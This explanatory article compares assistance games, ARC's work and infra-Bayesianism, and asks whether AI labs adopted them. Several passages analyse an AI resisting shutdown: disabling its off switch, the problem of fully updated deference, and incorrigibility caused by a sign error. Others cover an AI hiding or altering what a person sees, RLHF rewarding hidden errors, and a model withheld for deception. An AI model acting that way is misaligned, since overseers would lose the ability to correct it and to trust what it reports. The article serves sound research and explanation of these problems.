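# Assistance games, ARC's research and infra-Bayesianism: three theory-first approaches to AI alignment and their uptake by AI companies

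## What are the three research programmes, and what would count as adoption?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build and use it intend. It is hard because developers don't write out a modern model's behaviour by hand. They set up a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until the outputs score well. A model may score well because it is helpful, or because it has picked up some other aim that earns the same score. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

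The best-known alignment method at the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare outputs and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the main model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes RLHF as a key technique behind ChatGPT. The main worry is that the model learns to produce what people approve of, which may differ from what is true or wanted once people can no longer check the work.

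Assistance games, the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and infra-Bayesianism are three theory-first programmes in AI alignment. Each begins with a formal statement of the problem and seeks guarantees or general methods before anyone tests them on large models. In much other alignment research, researchers start with an existing model, look for bad behaviour and change the training. The question is whether AI companies have adopted anything from the three programmes, and whether it matters if they have not.

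The usual reason for putting theory first is that testing can find failures but cannot show that an important class of problems is absent. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit with founders from cryptography, makes this argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies heavily on theory. Its researchers drop an algorithm as soon as they can see a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down, so they can rule out most ideas on paper without implementing them. ARC acknowledges that its researchers may therefore miss a method that would have worked thanks to some helpful structure that real models happen to have.

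### MIRI, the usual comparison

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the usual example of alignment theory that companies never used. Between 2013 and 2018 its researchers concentrated on foundational mathematics, including the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. By MIRI's own account, progress was slow, and by 2020 its leadership had become pessimistic that its research directions, or the field's, would produce results in time. MIRI is therefore a less clear example than it first appears, because labs can hardly adopt a theory that nobody has finished.

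MIRI now works mostly on communications and governance. MIRI (2025) reported a communications team of roughly seven people, a governance team, expected spending of about $7.1 million for the year, and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Its 2026 updates fit that aim and include a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a memo that collects Chinese statements on governing AI.

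### The three programmes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016. He wanted to know how people can keep control of machines that come to make decisions at least as well as people do. He argues that the danger comes from AI research's long-standing assumption that a machine has a fixed objective, which its designers know completely and correctly. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, proposes a machine that aims to help people get the future they prefer, is explicitly uncertain about their preferences, and treats their behaviour as evidence of them. An assistance game is one mathematical form of this idea, a two-player game in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows.

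Russell repeated the point in an autumn 2026 interview for Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*. He said that developers train chatbots to please, so the chatbots give people the answers they expect even when those answers are false. As a remedy, he again proposed an AI that is never fully certain of its goal.

By 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell also had smaller sums at the time from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and the US defence research agency DARPA. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*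 records a renewal in January 2021 of $11,955,246 over another five years.

These figures overstate the size of the assistance-games programme, because CHAI also does a lot of other work. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes research on recommender systems and a simple way to beat superhuman Go programs. The call for posters for CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), a meeting of about 250 invited people, listed 15 areas, one of which combined assistance games with human-AI collaboration. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists five names for the topic, including Russell's.

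Paul Christiano founded ARC as a nonprofit after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He and his colleagues expected ordinary training methods to lead to severe misalignment if scaled up far enough, and they wanted to know whether anyone could find methods that keep working at any scale. Their best-known problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true rather than what a human would believe. More recently they have worked on heuristic arguments, which are meant to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would. Christiano and Wiblin call ARC's work a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely.

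The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is much smaller than CHAI. It lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, by Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), has nine authors, but visiting researchers contributed to the project, so that number is only a rough guide to ARC's staff size. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives a range of one to ten full-time people for the whole line of work.

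Public records of ARC's funding are incomplete. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which summarises a database of donations, lists $2.52 million, mostly from 2022, including $2.18 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. That total excludes a two-year, $1.25 million grant from Open Philanthropy, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Some of this money may have paid for work other than theory, because ARC then also housed ARC Evals, a project that tested AI models and later became the separate organisation METR (METR, *Paul Christiano*).

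Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (screen name Diffractor) started infra-Bayesianism and published the first posts on it in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes five months of joint work, in which Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems while Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote everything up. They wanted to know what a learner can still guarantee when the true environment is not among the hypotheses it can represent, a situation theorists call non-realizability. This looks unavoidable for a powerful AI, since the world contains the AI itself and other things at least as complex.

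Most reinforcement learning theory, which studies systems that learn from rewards, assumes that this problem does not arise. Kosoy told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, that anyone who wants alignment to be provable in some mathematical model will have to deal with the problem.

The programme is only partly an alternative to MIRI. Filan introduced Kosoy as a MIRI research associate, and MIRI has helped fund the work. MIRI had also promoted several of the puzzles that Kosoy hoped to solve, such as how to describe an agent that is part of the physical world. The group reading of the first posts took place on a chat server for MIRIx, a MIRI programme that supported outside groups of researchers. The work now centres on CORAL, a small donor-funded group that Kosoy leads.

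### What counts as adoption

Companies can draw on a research programme in stronger and weaker ways. Direct use means that a company trains, tests or deploys its models with a method from the programme. Suppose a university group proves that a certain score, which anyone can compute from a model's answers, rises whenever the model flatters its user. A lab would be using that work directly if it computed the score for every new model and held back the ones that scored too high.

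If researchers at the lab read the proof, find the score too slow to compute, and hire people to write questions that tempt a model into flattery, that is problem uptake. They have adopted the question but are answering it with their own methods. If the lab ignores the paper but hires the student who proved the theorem to run one of its safety teams, that is influence through people, even if the team never uses the score.

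Influence through people is the weakest of these grades because a person brings much besides the theory. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that governs safety and security practices across the company. Its announcement mentions his founding of ARC, his government work and his part in RLHF, but not the use of ARC's methods. RLHF itself doesn't count as something labs took from ARC either, because Christiano led the research for the paper behind it, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in 2017, four years before he left OpenAI.

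A company's practice can also resemble a programme's ideas without being influenced by them, because people who face the same problem often reach similar answers. For example, a chatbot might ask a clarifying question before it deletes a user's files. The theory of assistance games supports this sort of caution, but so does common sense, and engineers who had never heard of Russell might well train a model to do it after a user complained.

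The mistake is even easier to make when a theory is very general. Russell reports a formal result that many of the settings other AI safety groups study fit within the assistance-game framework. This generality is a mathematical strength, but it also means that work can resemble the framework even when the people who did it took nothing from it.

Showing that a theory influenced a lab's work requires evidence linking the two. The lab's paper might cite the theory as the source of its method, researchers from the programme might be among the paper's authors, or the lab itself might say where the idea came from. A passing mention among related work is weak evidence.

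Evidence of adoption must also show that a company used the programme's work. Hilton and colleagues report that an internal OpenAI model refuted one of ARC's conjectures as part of a direct collaboration, and they thank two people at OpenAI by name. This is solid evidence of contact between ARC and a lab, but the help they describe went from the lab to ARC. If there is no evidence of adoption, some doubt remains because labs do not publish everything they do in training. Still, a company that had relied on a theory for years would probably have left some trace of it.

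The people who started and funded this work have not all treated adoption as the goal. Open Philanthropy's main reason for the first CHAI grant was field-building. It hoped to draw more researchers into AI safety and establish the subject within machine learning. It also forecast a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The forecast did not include use by companies. Russell set a more demanding standard. He wrote that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", and wanted CHAI's approach to become the normal one in mainstream AI.

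One argument for funding theory whether or not companies adopt it is that outside funders should support the alignment work that labs have no reason to do themselves. If this is right, a lab's failure to adopt such work does not count against the work.

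## How does an assistance game make an AI defer to people?

Russell's proposed machine is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this description into a game with exact rules. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what reward a person is pursuing by watching them act.

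That technique isn't enough by itself. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will seek coffee for itself. The technique also assumes the person acts as efficiently as if nobody were watching, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore gave the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, and made the person a player who can choose to teach.

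### The rules of the game

The players are a person and an AI (a robot, in the original). The game consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the AI;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible goals, each labelled by a parameter θ, and a reward function that gives the value of a state and a pair of actions under each θ;
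- a prior, meaning the starting probability of each combination of initial state and θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with an initial state and a θ drawn from the prior. Only the person observes θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, and each sees the other's action. The AI chooses its actions using only the history of states and actions, not the rewards, so it can't infer the goal from the rewards it receives.

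The AI keeps a probability for every possible goal θ, and theorists call these probabilities its belief. When the person acts, the AI multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the AI starts with equal probabilities for coffee and tea. It assumes that people who want coffee reach for the grinder nine times in ten, and people who want tea one time in ten. If the person reaches for the grinder, the probability of coffee rises from 50% to 90%. The assumed frequencies are the AI's human model, and several of the objections to assistance games are about whether that model is right.

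Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI can play its part in the best pair of strategies using only the current state and its belief about the person's goal. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though still hard. At first, the number of options to consider at each step grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their method also relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

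Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the original examples, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the person slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that it should make paperclips, and its 90 would be worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that they have little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.04 on the items they make but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

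In RLHF, developers fix their estimate of the reward before they train the model to maximise it, so nothing a user does later in a conversation can change that estimate. In an assistance game, the AI can keep learning about the reward from the person's behaviour throughout the task. The reward depends on the person's actual preferences (θ), not on their approval, so the AI gains nothing by tricking them into approving bad work.

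### Why an uncertain AI leaves its off switch alone

An AI with any fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an AI would let a person switch it off. In the game, the AI can take an action worth U to the person, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

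Suppose the person knows U and always chooses correctly. They allow the action when U is positive and block it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the AI's belief. Without the person, the AI has to choose using only the average E[U], so its best choice is worth max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

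Suppose an AI is considering deleting a folder of old files. With probability 0.8 the deletion is worth +10, and with probability 0.2 the folder holds the only copy of something important and the deletion is worth −20. Deleting it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking a person who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person would block the bad deletion. The AI therefore gains by asking, even though it is 80% confident that the deletion is good.

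Waiting is worth less to the AI if the person can make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability ε, the AI gets the 10 only when they correctly approve, and gets the −20 when they wrongly approve. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε, or 8 − 12ε. This falls below 4 once ε exceeds 1/3, and the AI then does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch.

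Their own model of error is more favorable to the person than a constant ε, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. The person approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. In the folder example with β = 10, the person wrongly blocks the good deletion 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. At β = 20, waiting is worth about 3.9, so the AI stops deferring. Later papers, including *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), have relaxed this model of human error.

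The AI's incentive to defer depends on the person's choices tracking U. If the AI were switched off at random, waiting would never be better than both acting immediately and switching itself off. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the net gain from waiting is σ² × S − |μ| × C, where S is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the AI is more uncertain about U or the person is better at judging it.

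Too much uncertainty makes the AI less useful, though. An AI with no idea what the person wants can't pick a sensible action to propose, and the problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The result about deferring also assumes that being asked doesn't burden the person. If each question made the person worse off by more than 4 in the folder example, even a perfect judge wouldn't be worth consulting.

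### What happens once the AI has learned the goal

The incentive to defer shrinks as the AI learns the person's preferences. If it becomes certain that deleting the folder is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the person mistakenly stops it. Even if that chance is one in a thousand, acting is worth more than waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that an AI that is certain of the person's preferences defers only to a perfectly rational person.

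The AI can also learn from sources other than the switch. Suppose it can read through the folder and work out whether anyone needs the files. Reading first and then deciding is worth 8, the same as deferring to a person who never errs and more than deferring to one who sometimes does. If the person might switch the AI off before it finishes reading, the AI has a reason to disable the switch first. The off-switch paper lists this possibility as an important limitation of its model.

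MIRI made this problem, which it calls fully updated deference, its main argument against CHAI's approach. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reduces the dispute to an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. That uncertainty gives it good reason to study people, but if its prior gave no probability to people not wanting paperclips, no amount of study will teach it that. Once it has learned the colour, it has no more reason to accept shutdown than an AI with a fixed goal.

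Defenders of assistance games reply that if an AI wrongly refuses to stop, the fault lies in its prior or its model of the person, not in the updating. They argue that if the prior included the person's true goal and the AI read the evidence correctly, then an AI that refuses to stop is right about what the person wants, and shutting it down would be a mistake by the person's own standards.

The defenders' logic is sound, but they concede most of the critics' point. People want an off switch mainly in case something in the design has gone wrong, and the theorem doesn't protect them when that happens. The defenders can still argue that an AI that defers while it is ignorant of human values would be useful until it learns them, which could take a long time because human values are so complicated.

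### Wrong priors and wrong models of people

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper that MIRI supported, shows that one sign error can stop an AI from deferring. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50 to the person. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so its uncertainty about θ no longer affects its choice and it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

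This disaster happens 5% of the time and causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the pair can gain in all the other cases together. An off switch alone doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates that ignoring it is worth more. If the AI is hard-wired to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the AI can find a way to avoid the switch altogether, it does so and the loss returns.

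None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the AI's probabilities are correct. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where such assumptions fail, so it should depend on as few of them as possible, for example only that one small, well-checked piece of code works. One possible fix is to have the AI follow orders for a trial period and check whether its model predicts them. Carey considers a similar proposal and replies that the AI would still be exposed to any errors the proposal doesn't cover.

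Even if an AI's code has no bugs, its model of how people behave can be wrong. Someone on a diet who eats a biscuit may care more about the biscuit than about losing weight, or may have slipped, and the behaviour looks the same either way. If the person keeps slipping, an AI that assumes people rarely slip will infer the wrong goal and grow more confident in it each time.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a case in which the prior includes the right goal and the person still can't correct the robot. The two take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. At a certain point, someone who wants shape A must put the next block at the side, while someone who wants shape B can put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone and would therefore choose the side half the time when they want B, so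 a block at the side only doubles the odds of A. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of B, it still considers B more likely and finishes B, as it also does if the person puts the block on top.

The remedy is to give the robot a better model of the person, one that assumes the person knows how the robot will interpret each move. Someone who wanted B would build on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer that a block at the side means A. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a single step for a class of games in which each goal has an action that can distinguish it from the others. Other researchers have doubted whether robots should rely on people to signal so deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a robot built this way responds more to what people do, even when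 its model of them is inaccurate.

### When the AI and the person see different things

The original game lets both players see the whole state of the world. In practice, an AI may have read files that its user hasn't opened, and the user may know things they haven't told the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference in information alone can make an AI act without deferring to a perfectly rational person whose goal it shares.

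In their example, the person wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one. Only the person knows the version and only the AI knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
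| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the pair earn 1 on average. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, they earn 1.75, the highest possible average. Running legacy code without asking can do little harm, and it lets the person infer from a request for permission that the code is modern.

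Communication would solve the problem if the AI could tell the person which code it had, because the person could then decide every case and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, can make the AI defer less often in the best joint strategy. Such changes never lower the expected payoff, so a designer who watched only the payoff wouldn't notice that the AI was deferring less.

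An AI may also gain by controlling what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as taking an action when another would have had the same effect on the world and left the person better informed. The paper identifies three incentives to interfere, all for an AI that shares the person's goal exactly.

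One reason for an AI to hide information is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and will install one from the list. The AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can only hide entries. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. This seems harmless, and a person who knows the policy learns that the versions left on the list are compatible.

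Another incentive for the AI to alter what a person sees is to learn their preferences, which is harder to defend. For example, a person may be choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both with ordinary processors. The AI makes one appear to have graphics processors, so that the choice reveals which kind the person prefers and the AI can make later choices for them. The last incentive arises from human error. A short summary that leaves out true details can lead to better decisions than the full manual if people misread the manual more often.

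Emmons and colleagues also proved that if the person understands the AI's whole policy, there is always a best joint strategy in which the AI withholds nothing. If both sides can talk freely, the AI doesn't need to interfere to share what it knows or to learn what the person wants. The researchers still expect the problem to matter in practice, because real communication takes time and people and AIs will sometimes misunderstand each other.

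Assistance games compare well with RLHF when an AI could hide its failures. Earlier research had shown that RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages, since people give better ratings when they see no errors. In a similar example from Emmons and colleagues, an AI installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. If the person then runs an experiment on that machine, the person and the AI together gain 1 if the software works and lose 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, and the pair get 0. If the AI turns logging back on, the person runs it only when the installation has worked, and the pair get 0.5 on average, so the AI's best strategy is to reveal its failures.

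### AssistanceZero

For most of a decade, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10^400 possible goals and trained an AI to play it well enough to help real people.

A person and an AI build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. They share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain one point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose one for each wrong one. Digging the foundations requires little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. The researchers tested the AI on houses it had not seen in training.

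Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The AI learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost a point, and the shared reward also rose and fell with the person's moves. The best of four versions built 7% of the house. One adjustment was to score the AI only on its own blocks. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an AI might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

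AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. This simulation requires a way to determine where each move leads and how valuable it is. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward.

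From the history of play, the network estimates the probabilities of each block type at every place in the finished house and of each possible next action by the person. Like AlphaZero's network, it also suggests promising moves and estimates future reward. The planner looks ahead by simulating an action, drawing a human response from the network's predictions, and scoring the result by averaging over the possible houses. After each batch of games, training brings the network's suggestions closer to the planner's choices and its predictions closer to the actual house and human actions.

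AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when paired with a simulated person. The simulated person's own building actions fell from about 200 to 158, and the share of the house that got finished rose from 71% to 80%. The results were just as good when the researchers turned off the look-ahead after training, so extra computation during play doesn't explain the advantage over PPO.

Simulating a person well was hard. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that maximised reward built far too fast and predicted real actions poorly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, perhaps because small errors accumulated. The best model combined imitation with planning. Playing alone, it finished 75% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people and 41% for the corresponding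 model that only imitated.

Using this human model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others that resemble ordinary AI products. One predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, much like a code-completion tool. The other starts from the same predictor and learns to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the usual training step before RLHF.

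| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how it responded to correction. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

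This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale, but weaker evidence that they beat the usual way of training AI models. The fine-tuned imitator learned from only nine sessions with the expert, and the comparison didn't include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would require people to judge single moves, such as whether a step left is better than a step up, which is hard to do. The AI's response to broken blocks shows that it treated human actions as evidence, but the experiment had no off switch, so it didn't test whether the AI would accept shutdown when it had something to lose.

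### What is missing for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might apply to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Training would encourage the assistant to ask questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation. The assistant would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would be given the real task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user can't see.

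The weakest part of this plan may be the simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants trained with different simulators. Using a larger language model as the simulator produced a better assistant when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on real human messages, but not when they only told it to play a user. As in Minecraft, data from real people seems hard to do without.

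Computation also limits how well a person and an AI can learn to play an assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times while the person's preferences change. It gives the first efficient learning methods that guarantee the two players, over time, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Even with ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies to search.

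That limit applies to the worst case, and games with a helpful structure may allow much better results. The guarantee holds only if the person, as well as the AI, follows a prescribed learning method.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply assistance games to language models without any training. They say that existing methods for solving these games, such as AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. This is the same calculation as in the off-switch game, except that REVOIR also counts the user's time and asks only if the improvement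 is worth it.

In a test of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often went ahead without asking. Ordinary reasoning models became less likely to ask for clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

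REVOIR still has the problem of the prior. A language model supplies both its list of possible meanings and its estimate of how much the user would like each result. If what the user wants isn't on the list, REVOIR can assign high probability to a wrong meaning and therefore not ask the user to clarify.

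## Have AI companies used assistance games?

CHAI has influenced AI companies through people, and researchers at one lab, DeepMind, openly built on some of its ideas. The evidence that companies have used assistance games directly is much weaker, and rests mostly on similarities between their practices and the theory. Labs train models on human feedback and tell them to look past the literal wording of a request, which is roughly what the theory recommends. But labs had other sources for these practices, which leave out the part of the theory that makes an AI defer to humans.

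### Where RLHF came from

RLHF looks like the best candidate for direct use of assistance games, since it also infers what people want from what they do. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says it builds on other work, though it notes that its method could be seen as an instance of CHAI's framework in which the person can only state preferences.

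Agents trained in video games and robot simulations. During training, people compared pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network learned to predict which clip a person would choose. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. All three papers appeared before CHAI opened. The main contribution in 2017 was scale. Akrour's group had worked on small problems with hand-coded features, while the new method handled Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

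The formula that links rewards to choices is even older. If the network gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). If the first clip's total is higher by 2, that probability is 88%. To allow for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 84%.

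The formula is the same curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a fallible person at the off switch, with r₁ − r₂ in place of U/β. The likeness probably comes from a common source rather than from borrowing. Christiano and colleagues credit a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry, which resembles the rating system for chess players, and a choice rule by Luce and Shepard. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite Luce for this way of modelling people.

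RLHF treats uncertainty differently from an assistance game. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, but the agent maximised the predictors' average. Suppose that four of five predictors assign +10 to deleting the folder of old files, and the fifth assigns −20. The average is 4, so the agent deletes the folder. If a reliable person were available, an AI in an assistance game with the same beliefs would ask them before deleting it.

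In the 2017 system, that disagreement might cause the software to send the clip to a person, whose answer would improve the reward for later training. The agent itself couldn't ask and had no incentive to. Even this limited use of uncertainty worsened performance on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose questions by how much the answers were likely to help, as an assistance game does, but left that to future work and cited other researchers for the idea.

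As background, Christiano and colleagues cite Russell among those worried about a mismatch between human values and AI objectives, and they cite his 2000 paper with Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning. They chose comparisons over demonstrations because people can't demonstrate some behaviours, such as how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

### DeepMind's reasons for preferring another method

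A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan based on learning a reward from feedback and training an agent to maximise it. They described an assistance game as a formal model of the same activity and said two insights from assistance games motivated their plan. The first was that an agent can work towards a reward it doesn't directly observe, which helps when nobody can give feedback on every step. The second was that alignment depends on finding efficient ways for people to communicate their intentions to a learning agent.

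This is the clearest evidence that an AI company took up a problem from assistance games, because DeepMind's researchers credited the question to CHAI's framework and then pursued it with their own method. But the influence was modest, since most of the plan's long list of open problems came from elsewhere, and Leike and colleagues cited two other groups alongside CHAI for the off-switch problem.

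They had two objections to using assistance games as a method. The first was that the designer must supply a prior over possible rewards, which replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior. The second was that the best joint strategy prescribes the person's behavior as well as the AI's, and developers can't dictate how users behave. For example, an efficient solution might have the user send θ to the AI in an agreed code at the start, after which both would pursue a known reward. But a user who knew θ precisely enough to do this could write it down as the AI's objective instead.

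AssistanceZero partly addresses the first objection, since its prior came from a collection of real Minecraft houses. It addresses the second much less. People in the experiment didn't have to follow a prescribed strategy, but they could see a blueprint of the finished house. People who commission a report or a piece of software often discover what they want only when they see a draft, and the experiment didn't test whether an assistant could help them work that out.

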